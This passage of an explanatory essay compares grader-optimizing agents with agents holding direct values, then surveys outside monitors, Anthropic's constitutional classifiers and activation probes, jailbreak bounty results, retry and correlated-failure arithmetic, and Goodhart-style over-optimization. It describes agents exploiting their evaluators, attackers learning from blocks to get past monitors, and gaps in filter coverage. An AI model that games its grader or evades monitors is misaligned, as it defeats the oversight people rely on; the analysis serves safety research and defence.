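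Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disputes the premise more directly. He agrees that a grader is easy to trick if it sees only the finished plan. If an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the grader may be unable to tell what the sequence is for. But Shah thinks a good grader would also see the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. It would give low scores to any plan to look for errors in the grader, and to any plan that made the agent much more capable without improving the grader to match. The grader could still have errors, as long as this particular agent could not exploit them.

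Shah's reply shows that a grader need not be insecure. Its security depends on how much it knows and how far the agent's abilities exceed its own. But Shah describes what a good grader would do without explaining how to build one, and seeing the agent's reasoning helps only if that reasoning reveals why the agent chose the plan. Turner's premise is a plausible forecast for a fixed grader and a very wide search, but it is too strong as a claim about every possible grader.

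### Choosing what feels good and aiming to feel good

Byrnes objects that the essays blur two kinds of agent. One has an algorithm that lists plans and a part that grades them. The other also has a world model that includes its own grader, and its best-scoring plans are plans for getting a high score from that grader. Byrnes thinks the first description is almost a tautology when applied to people, who do what they feel motivated to do. The second fits only hedonists, who think about how to feel good and do whatever leads to that.

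If Byrnes is right, an agent can have a grader and still care about diamonds, because its plans are about diamonds and the grader is just how it prefers some plans to others. Turner replied that he found no disagreement in this comment, since he was not asking designers to remove grading from an AI's mind. After they talked further, he blamed his own unclear writing and added a note to the first essay saying that grader-optimization means the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes.

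Shah tested whether that definition can classify an actual program. In an appendix to the third essay, Turner sketches code for an agent that values diamonds:

1. The agent starts with an empty plan. Its world model predicts the consequences, and its "diamond shard" (Turner's term for the part of the agent that values diamonds) evaluates them.
2. A generative model, which produces ideas like those it has learned from, suggests five changes to the plan.
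3. The agent adopts a change if the diamond shard gives the new consequences a higher value.
4. It repeats this until no suggestion is an improvement, and then it acts.

Shah thought this looked like a standard planner that searches for high outputs from an evaluator. He asked why it was not a grader-optimizer and what change would make it one.

Turner named two differences between a grader-optimizer and his agent. A grader-optimizer would evaluate a plan by how a diamond grader would rate it, while his agent evaluates it by the diamonds it expects. The two would also consider different plans, because the part that suggests plans would have a different training history. An agent rewarded for high grades learns tricks for raising grades, and it will readily think of studying the grader's code. Turner compared an animal-welfare activist with a businessman, who rate plans differently and also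 think of different ones. He admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction and could offer examples but no satisfactory definition.

Shah answered that this makes safety depend on the agent's training history, which the essays mostly leave out. He also thinks the search method explains much of the difference. If an unrestricted search for whatever plan maximizes the diamond shard's output replaced the five suggestions, the agent would find more plans that fool its evaluator, even though the evaluator had not changed.

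A commenter on the essays illustrates the same mechanism with an example. Suppose a program generates pictures with a network trained on photographs of faces, and a flawed face detector picks the best one. The chosen picture will probably look like a face, because the generator rarely produces anything else. But a program that searches all possible arrangements of pixels can find noise that gets extremely high scores from the same detector.

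These replies do not refute the premise that a grader-optimizer has a reason to fool its grader, mainly because the premise follows from the definition of a grader-optimizer. But the premise does not show that every agent with a separate evaluator is a grader-optimizer. LeCun's planner and Turner's code both keep changes that improve an evaluator's rating. The important practical difference may be where their candidate plans come from, which a designer can restrict in either system.

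### Values as influences on decisions

Turner's own proposal starts by defining a value, unusually, as an influence on decisions that becomes active in some range of situations. For example, a student values doing well at school if, in many situations, something in the student's decision-making favours actions that lead to learning and good grades.

He describes a person who values candy as having perhaps a few thousand small rules, built up by experience. One rule makes the person reach for candy when it is in view. Another makes getting candy the next subgoal when the person is hungry and candy is obtainable. A third makes the person salivate on hearing the word "candy" while hungry. The person would still value candy if the salivation rule disappeared, or if some rules became a little weaker or responded to the word "sweets" instead.

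A scoring function that a planner maximizes over all plans has much less room for error than a decision rule, because one greatly overrated plan can outscore every good one. A faulty rule does harm when the agent meets the situation that triggers it, and the agent has no special reason to seek that situation out. Turner gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency.

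On this account, Turner considers it a category mistake to speak of maximizing a value. The part of a brain that makes someone pursue candy pushes them towards certain actions, and may not contain any number to maximize. A scientist who looked for the stimulus that made those neurons fire hardest would probably find something bizarre, which would not show how to give the person a life full of candy.

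A delivery robot could have values of this kind without any scorer. Training might leave it with habits of slowing down near small moving figures, avoiding the playground when school ends and turning back from crowded paths. If it lost the playground habit, the other two would still protect most children. But a school trip on the towpath, at an hour when the robot has never met children there, might not trigger any of the habits strongly enough. Turner's essay includes a warning from Charles Foster, one of its early readers, that an influence designers instil in one context won't necessarily be active in another where they want it.

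Another reader doubted that such values are as tolerant of error as the candy example suggests. Strengthening the candy value slightly might push the agent past a threshold where killing everyone and taking their candy looks attractive. Turner agreed that such sudden changes can happen and called them a key source of danger. He wants to learn which alterations cause them and which are harmless. Byrnes added that agents with graders can tolerate small errors too. A grader that compared each plan with a billion learned patterns and averaged the results would work about as well with a few patterns missing.

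The most far-reaching objection to the fourth premise is that a maturing agent may come to pursue its values as explicit goals. A commenter imagines value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. He formed his habits of hard work in classrooms, and nothing on the island triggers them. To keep studying, he has to recognize working hard as a goal and plan for it. The commenter expects highly intelligent agents to do this with all their values, merge the results into one objective and then maximize it. A kind person with many ordinary scruples might reason their way to an extreme form of utilitarianism in a similar way. Errors in that final objective would be as dangerous as errors in a grader.

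A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent's existing values would decide whether to take such a step. Someone who values time with their family would not usually start by spending years turning that value into a formula. The defender also doubted that many people with ordinary childhood values abandon them for a theory, and suggested that an AI in need of a successor could avoid the risk by copying itself. Neither writer had evidence from AI systems. The claim that values can be imperfect is sound for an agent that keeps acting on many partial influences, but nobody has shown that a very capable agent would keep doing so.

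### Whether a reflective agent avoids fooling itself

When an agent can think about its own thinking, its values affect what it chooses to consider next, as they affect its other decisions. Turner imagines an AI that wants diamonds and could spend the next hour either simulating a hostile superintelligence that would try to talk it into a worthless plan, or looking for improvements to its method of making diamonds. The AI predicts that the simulation would leave it deceived and with fewer diamonds, so it works on the method.

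Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the essays with Turner, suggested a more formal version. The agent has its evaluator rate the plan "search everything for whatever this evaluator rates highest". An evaluator that accounts for its own flaws will predict that the search will turn up something that only looks good. It will therefore give the plan a low rating, which makes a very wide search a bad idea by the agent's own standards.

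Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for many years, questions how much difference this makes. He says that considering more plans makes him more likely to find an excellent unusual one, but also more likely to find one that appeals to him and would end very badly. He can direct his search more carefully, or improve his judgement so that he can search more widely without as much risk. He wonders whether it would still make sense to deny that he is a grader-optimizer if he did both and ended up considering a great many plans. He also points out that people already fall for propaganda and for bad ideas of their own.

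Turner replied that it does make sense, because Dai's search serves something else he wants. Dai would not be eager to be given the plan he would rate highest of all. He might be curious about it, but he would not want to evaluate it and carry it out, whereas a grader-optimizer would.

Turner accepts that an agent with direct values can make serious mistakes. In a reader's example, value-child learns some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make this mistake and die from it, but he would not have been looking for a way to fool himself. One value can also lead an agent to misapply another. Someone's taste for luxury might lead them to think of buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that the purchase appeals to their altruism.

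This answer establishes a difference in motive, but Dai's worry is about results. A wide enough search can reach a disastrous plan without anyone intending it, and an agent can avoid the dangerous parts of the search only if it can predict where they are. The fifth premise still holds as a claim about what a reflective agent would try to do, but the agent's success would depend on how well it understands its own weaknesses.

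Reflection also protects whatever values the agent already has. Byrnes notes that an AI may have a different concept of diamonds from its programmer's. The AI may then count a clever new way to make "diamonds" as a success when the programmer would call it an exploited loophole. This conflict is between the AI and its programmer, not between parts of the AI, and careful self-examination by the AI will not remove it.

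### Getting the intended values into the agent

Shah's main criticism is that the comparison between the two children takes the difficult step for granted. He asks why the mother would get value-child and not an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work. That boy might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades, which isn't what his mother wanted, even though he isn't trying to fool anyone.

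The same thing could happen with the diamond-seeking AI. If it puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera during training and the trainers mistakenly reward it, they teach it to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward it while it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may one day fill the universe with clear quartz. To prevent this, trainers have to judge accurately what the agent did and why. Shah concludes that instilling the right values in training requires the same ability that a secure grader would need.

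A defender of the essays replied that a grader-optimizer has more requirements. Designers have to make an agent that pursues the grades and a grader that the agent cannot exploit. With an agent that values diamonds, they only have to instil the value. Shah thinks this count is misleading because accurate evaluation would solve both problems. But he acknowledged a weakness in his argument. Evaluation that is 80% of the way to a full solution might be enough to instil a value, while a grader that has to withstand a capable agent's search might need more than 99%.

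That possibility is the best reason to prefer Turner's design. It would hold if training mistakes tended to cancel out or fade, and fail if the agent learned them as consistently as the intended lesson. The essays and the discussions don't settle which is more likely. Turner summed up how he thought he and Shah rated the difficulties:

| Task | Turner's rating | Shah's rating, as Turner understood it |
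|---|---|---|
| Making an agent that pursues a grader's scores | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Making an agent that holds an intended value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from the agent that pursues scores | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results from the agent that holds the value | Hard | Hard |

Shah also thinks graders have an advantage that the essays neglect. Designers who instil a value have to decide beforehand what to reward, for example diamonds or sapphires. A grader can leave the choice open and approve plans that help people work out which they prefer. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would choose grader-optimizers, because people often don't know what they want an AI to want. He and the defender ended their exchange agreeing that neither design was obviously more promising, although the defender still favoured direct values.

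The sixth premise is therefore the weakest part of Turner's case. His argument gives designers a good reason not to want an agent that pursues grades for their own sake, but it doesn't show that they can reliably produce the alternative. In practice, Turner and Shah disagree less than the debate suggests. Shah doesn't propose building a grader-optimizer on purpose. He would use the best available grader during training, which Turner doesn't object to, and he expects most near-future AI systems to end up with direct goals.

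### Character training and written constitutions

Some developers of language models already rely in part on values spread through a single network. They write a description of the character a model should have, then train the model until it tends to behave that way. The finished model has no separate module that checks each answer against the description.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is a detailed example. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and gives reasons for the conduct it prescribes, though it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic trains Claude to understand the document and uses it to produce and grade training data, so an evaluator helps shape the model. This is compatible with Turner's argument, but it is also open to Shah's objection.

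The document explains why Anthropic gives Claude values of its own, and the explanation resembles the story of the two children. Developers could train an AI to care only about conforming to an outside authority, such as a company or a written constitution. Such an AI might refuse to help build a biological weapon because the constitution forbids it, without caring about the people the weapon would harm. Anthropic worries that if this AI rejected the authority, it would have no other ethical grounding. Anthropic also worries that training for obedience and indifference could have unwanted effects on the AI's other behaviour.

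An AI that acts on its own best judgement has the opposite weakness, since that judgement may be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match its description. It therefore asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even where Claude's other values might seem to favour doing so. The company describes good values and this priority on oversight as insurance for each other. If training fails to instil good values, people should still be able to correct the model, and if the model ever rejects their oversight, its values should still lead it to treat them decently. But training has to instil both in the same network, so a single flaw in training could weaken both.

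## The case for outside monitors around a trained model

Some developers train values into a model as well as they can, then add monitors outside the network to guard against flaws in that training. The monitors can block the model's actions but don't set its goals.

Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes outside monitors. It puts good supervision and robust training first, then adds defences to limit the damage "even if the AI system is misaligned", because some flaws are likely to remain. Engineers would restrict the model's access, keep logs and run audits, as they might with an employee who could be working against the company. A monitor that uses little compute would check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more.

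Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a more ambitious monitor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor checks each consequential action before the program carries it out. For the delivery robot, the predictor might put the chance of a collision near the playground at 1 in 2,000. If the company's limit were 1 in 100,000, the robot would have to propose another route.

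### Vetoes and scores

If a monitor can only pass or veto plans, rather than score them, then once a plan passes, the agent gains nothing by pushing it further in the direction the monitor favours.

Turner's objection to capped scores also applies to vetoes, since many bad plans may pass. A veto can still work because the agent proposing the plans isn't looking for the monitor's mistakes, so those mistakes matter only when the agent happens to propose a bad plan that the monitor misses. If the agent proposes something harmful on 1 task in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of such proposals, harm gets through on 1 task in 20,000.

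The protection weakens when the robot can keep proposing routes until one passes. If its planner keeps the fastest route that passes, its choice is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(p) = \text{pass}$$

Here $U$ is speed and $M$ is the monitor's verdict. If the monitor overlooks a single dangerous shortcut and that shortcut is the fastest option, the planner will choose it.

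People can search in the same way. If a monitor misses a fraction $m$ of harmful requests, and each attempt is a fresh draw, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

If a monitor misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. Attackers who learn from each refusal will do better, and those who keep repeating one idea will do worse.

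An Anthropic test shows that retries can weaken live blocking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a monitor that has Claude label each conversation for possible misuse right after it replies. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), using these labels to block conversations live would cut the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because blocked users learn what triggered the block and try something else. Anthropic therefore runs the labelling in the background and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff. Attackers can no longer use blocks to learn what the monitor detects, but the monitor no longer stops the first harmful answer.

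If developers train the agent on the monitor's verdicts, they reward whatever gets past the monitor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training the monitor itself. To enable the kind of serious harm the paper considers, a guardrail predictor would have to be wrong on many related questions, or very wrong on some. Training is unlikely to produce such a pattern of errors, a "needle in a haystack", without a signal that guides it there. The design therefore forbids rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

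### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field and could take a non-expert through a long technical process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

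1. Developers write a constitution, in this case a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemistry, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Further programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
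4. Anthropic trains one language model to classify users' prompts and another to classify the guarded model's answers. It mixes in ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.
5. In use, the input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer token by token. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer at that point.

The list used to train the classifiers is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of Claude's character. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the guarded model.

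The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. It uses a value head, like AlphaZero, but the head estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, training gradually shifts to using the highest estimate so far as the prediction:

$$P_k = \max_{j \le k}\, \sigma(z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the head's raw output at token $j$, and $P_k$ is the prediction after $k$ tokens. The classifier is therefore built much like a critic, but developers use it as a veto.

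One of the two systems behind the 2025 results was a prototype that Anthropic built for maximum robustness. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. No submitted attack got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

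The improved system had smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. People spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with this low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

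Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the human attacks. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against a model with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the outside classifiers lowered the success rate far more than safety training did. The sample is unusual, however, because the attackers had written the prompts to get past classifiers. They often softened their questions to do so, which probably explains why so few worked even on the model with no safety training.

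### Reading the guarded model's activity

The first generation of constitutional classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, and some harmful exchanges looked innocent when a classifier checked only one side. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead use a single exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt. This roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but required 50% more computing. To reduce that, they added a smaller classifier in front, which passes on only about 10% of traffic.

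The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*. As the guarded model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ contains the activations from all the model's layers at token $t$. The model already computes these, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training averages the probe's raw output over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a false alarm.

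When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system calls an outside classifier and combines the raw scores of the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The first row below is for their rebuild of the first-generation design.

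| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

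Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction in computing is large and clear, but the evidence for better protection rests on very few events. If the final system were only as secure as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would uncover at most one serious vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the rate in the first row, this would happen about 12% of the time. These figures make the simplifying assumption that all attempts are independent and equally skilled. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system during 1,700 hours of testing, though experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

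Automated tools for finding jailbreaks are improving. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Developers can use a tool like this to fix a monitor's weaknesses before attackers find them. The result also suggests that it will become easy for attackers to make large numbers of attempts.

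Google is also working on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that use probes as a first check, before a classifier that takes more compute.

A probe has its own weights and training, but its only input is the guarded model's activations, so the monitor partly depends on the network it watches. In Anthropic's system, about 94.5% of exchanges never reach the outside classifier, so only the probe screens them. If the guarded model doesn't represent some danger internally, the probe can't detect it. If further training changes what the activations mean, engineers have to refit the probe, just as they would have to repair a guardrail tied to the robot's 17th variable. Anthropic sees an advantage in reading activations because it thinks attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its activations.

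Self-assessment is even less independent of the model, because the same network writes the answer and assesses it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The assessments improve as the model becomes more capable, but a training flaw that distorts the model's judgement may also distort the assessments.

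### What a filter leaves out

The classifiers in these studies were built to guard against weapons of mass destruction, not to catch fraud. Similarly, a robot's monitor built for playgrounds would not detect a cyclist on the towpath. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes this objection by proving that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, and that no guardrail can block all the dangerous programs while letting through all the others. These proofs rule out a perfect monitor but still allow for one that makes very few mistakes.

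Learned monitors can also recognize some harms missing from their training examples. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, and detection of the missing category hardly fell. The underlying model had presumably read a great deal about both, so the test is weaker evidence that monitors would recognize dangers nobody has yet described.

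A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Intent is harder to filter than content. A toxicology student and a poisoner can send the same question, and a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone. Similarly, a robot that avoids a playground to protect children may propose the same route as one that avoids it only because of the monitor.

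In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models respond to harmful prompts that a filter can't tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. They also show that a filter on outputs can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. They conclude that developers can't make an AI safe by leaving intelligence to the model and judgement to an outside filter.

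The proofs show that such models can exist, but not that current models are like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may behave in contrived ways. The results also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. A probe has some access, so the proofs don't rule out that one could work, but they don't show that it will.

Ball and colleagues object that if the guardrail in Bengio's proposal has to be as capable as the agent it checks, there is little reason to keep using the untrusted agent. A company might still want both, with the agent carrying out tasks and the predictor answering questions about them. But these roles are hard to keep separate in practice because, as Bengio concedes, a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results.

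Blocking an action doesn't remove the agent's reason for proposing it. If a monitor keeps a robot that cares too much about speed off the park path, the robot may propose a short cut through the school car park. Supporters of monitors accept this because they rely on training to give the agent good aims and on the monitor to limit the damage when training fails. This works best when failures are occasional. A capable agent with persistently bad aims would keep searching for an action that serves them and passes the monitor, which is the pressure the veto was supposed to avoid.

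### Whether layers fail independently

Defenders reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice usually lies over a solid part of another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

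For two layers that miss harmful requests at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the exact rate at which both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives the following results. The last column treats attempts as independent.

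| Correlation between misses | Both layers miss | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 88% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 99% |

At the highest correlation, the weaker layer adds nothing, because it misses everything the better one misses. At a correlation of 0.25, the two layers let through about four times as many harmful requests as they would if their misses were independent.

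Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about this size. They gave pairs drawn from 15 open models the same true and false statements, and counted how often both accepted a false one. The correlation was 0.25 for the models' written verdicts and 0.28 for probes that read the models' activity. Probes reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false statements, but only because each probe was more accurate than the written verdicts. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed the rate of shared errors.

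*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of AI judge made largely the same mistakes, so using one to back up the other helped little.

Cunningham and colleagues have more encouraging evidence. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, the scores of their probe and an outside classifier were less correlated than those of two outside classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. This doesn't contradict Gorbett and colleagues, who compared probes with probes and written verdicts with written verdicts. A mixed pair may well be more diverse. But even with a lower correlation, both layers can still miss the same attacks, and a skilled attacker will look for those.

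The layers in Anthropic's system also have a common origin. The probe reads one Claude model, the outside classifier is another Claude model with further training, and both learned from examples based on the same kind of written rules. If the rules omit a danger, neither layer has learned to detect it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software that AI models write, defend and test, since a blind spot in the shared model can affect every stage.

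The formula above applies when both layers check every request and either can block it. In Anthropic's final system, the outside classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if the probe doesn't flag it or if the combined score misses it. If the probe fails to flag 1% of harmful exchanges and the next stage misses 2% of the rest, about 3% get through in total, and improving the outside classifier can't bring that below 1%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

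## Does harder search exploit a separate evaluator?

Byrnes and Turner both expect a capable planner to find its evaluator's mistakes. The harm depends on how those mistakes are distributed. A harder search still finds better plans if the mistakes follow a bell curve and are independent of a plan's quality. But if a few mistakes are enormous, a hard enough search will mostly find plans that the evaluator greatly overrates.

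### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each plan has a true value $V$ and the evaluator scores it at $V+E$, where $E$ is an error. Across all plans, $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ standard normal draws, the winning score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Because $V$ and $E$ vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score $s$:

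$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E=s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

For 10 plans, $m_n$ is about 1.54, so the winning score averages about 2.18 and the winner's true value about 1.09. For 1,000 plans, the figures are about 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate, known as the optimizer's curse, more than doubles, but so does the true value. The planner's owner would be disappointed to get 2.29 from a plan that scored 4.58, but would still prefer that to getting 1.09.

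A noisier evaluator slows the gains from harder search but doesn't reverse them. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, true value accounts for a fifth of each score on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average score of about 7.25 and an average true value of about 1.45.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme. Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 also triggers a fault in the evaluator, which adds a huge number to the plan's score. The number varies widely from fault to fault and is unrelated to the plan's true value. If a search includes any such plans, the planner picks the one with the largest addition, and that plan's true value is 0 on average.

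| Plans compared | True value with normal errors only | Chance of meeting a fault | True value with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A company that tested this planner with 100 plans at a time would notice almost nothing wrong. But with 100,000 plans at a time, it would do no better than picking a plan at random.

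Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual cause is that one of them is extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this to evaluators. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They considered an agent that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold $t$, with errors independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then

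$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, selection achieves nothing. But if the errors have a very light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case where true value has the heavier tail "benign", because optimization remains useful.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how harder search affects the true value of the chosen option when that value has a maximum, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. If the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, true value approaches the maximum as search gets harder. If the tail of the errors falls exponentially, true value levels off below the maximum. If the errors are heavy-tailed, true value eventually returns to the average of a random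 choice.

Whether the evaluator's errors are independent of a plan's true value matters as much as the shape of the errors' tail. Suppose half of the plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good plans and 2 on bad ones. About 70% of the plans that score above 2 are good, but the share falls to 50% above 3 and about 2% above 5. The errors are normally distributed in both groups, yet a search hard enough to find scores above 5 nearly always ends in a bad plan. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An evaluator could easily have this flaw, because people usually train it on sensible plans and few terrible ones.

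Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to keep a policy in training away from an evaluator's worst errors, which developers often hope it will do. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing an answer that scores over a million. A policy that writes such answers once in 100,000 attempts can have an average score at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, a 10-point rise would need a KL divergence of at least 50.

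The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings of text found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These results are reassuring about the two fairly small reward models they tested, but they are weaker evidence about errors, because Kwa and colleagues could measure only the total scores, and their guarantees for light tails assume an independence that they think real evaluators lack.

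### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization in language models. Measuring true quality at every stage of training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

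The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score. These curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The first is for reinforcement learning and the second for best-of-$n$ sampling. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. To find the peak of the first curve, set its slope to zero:

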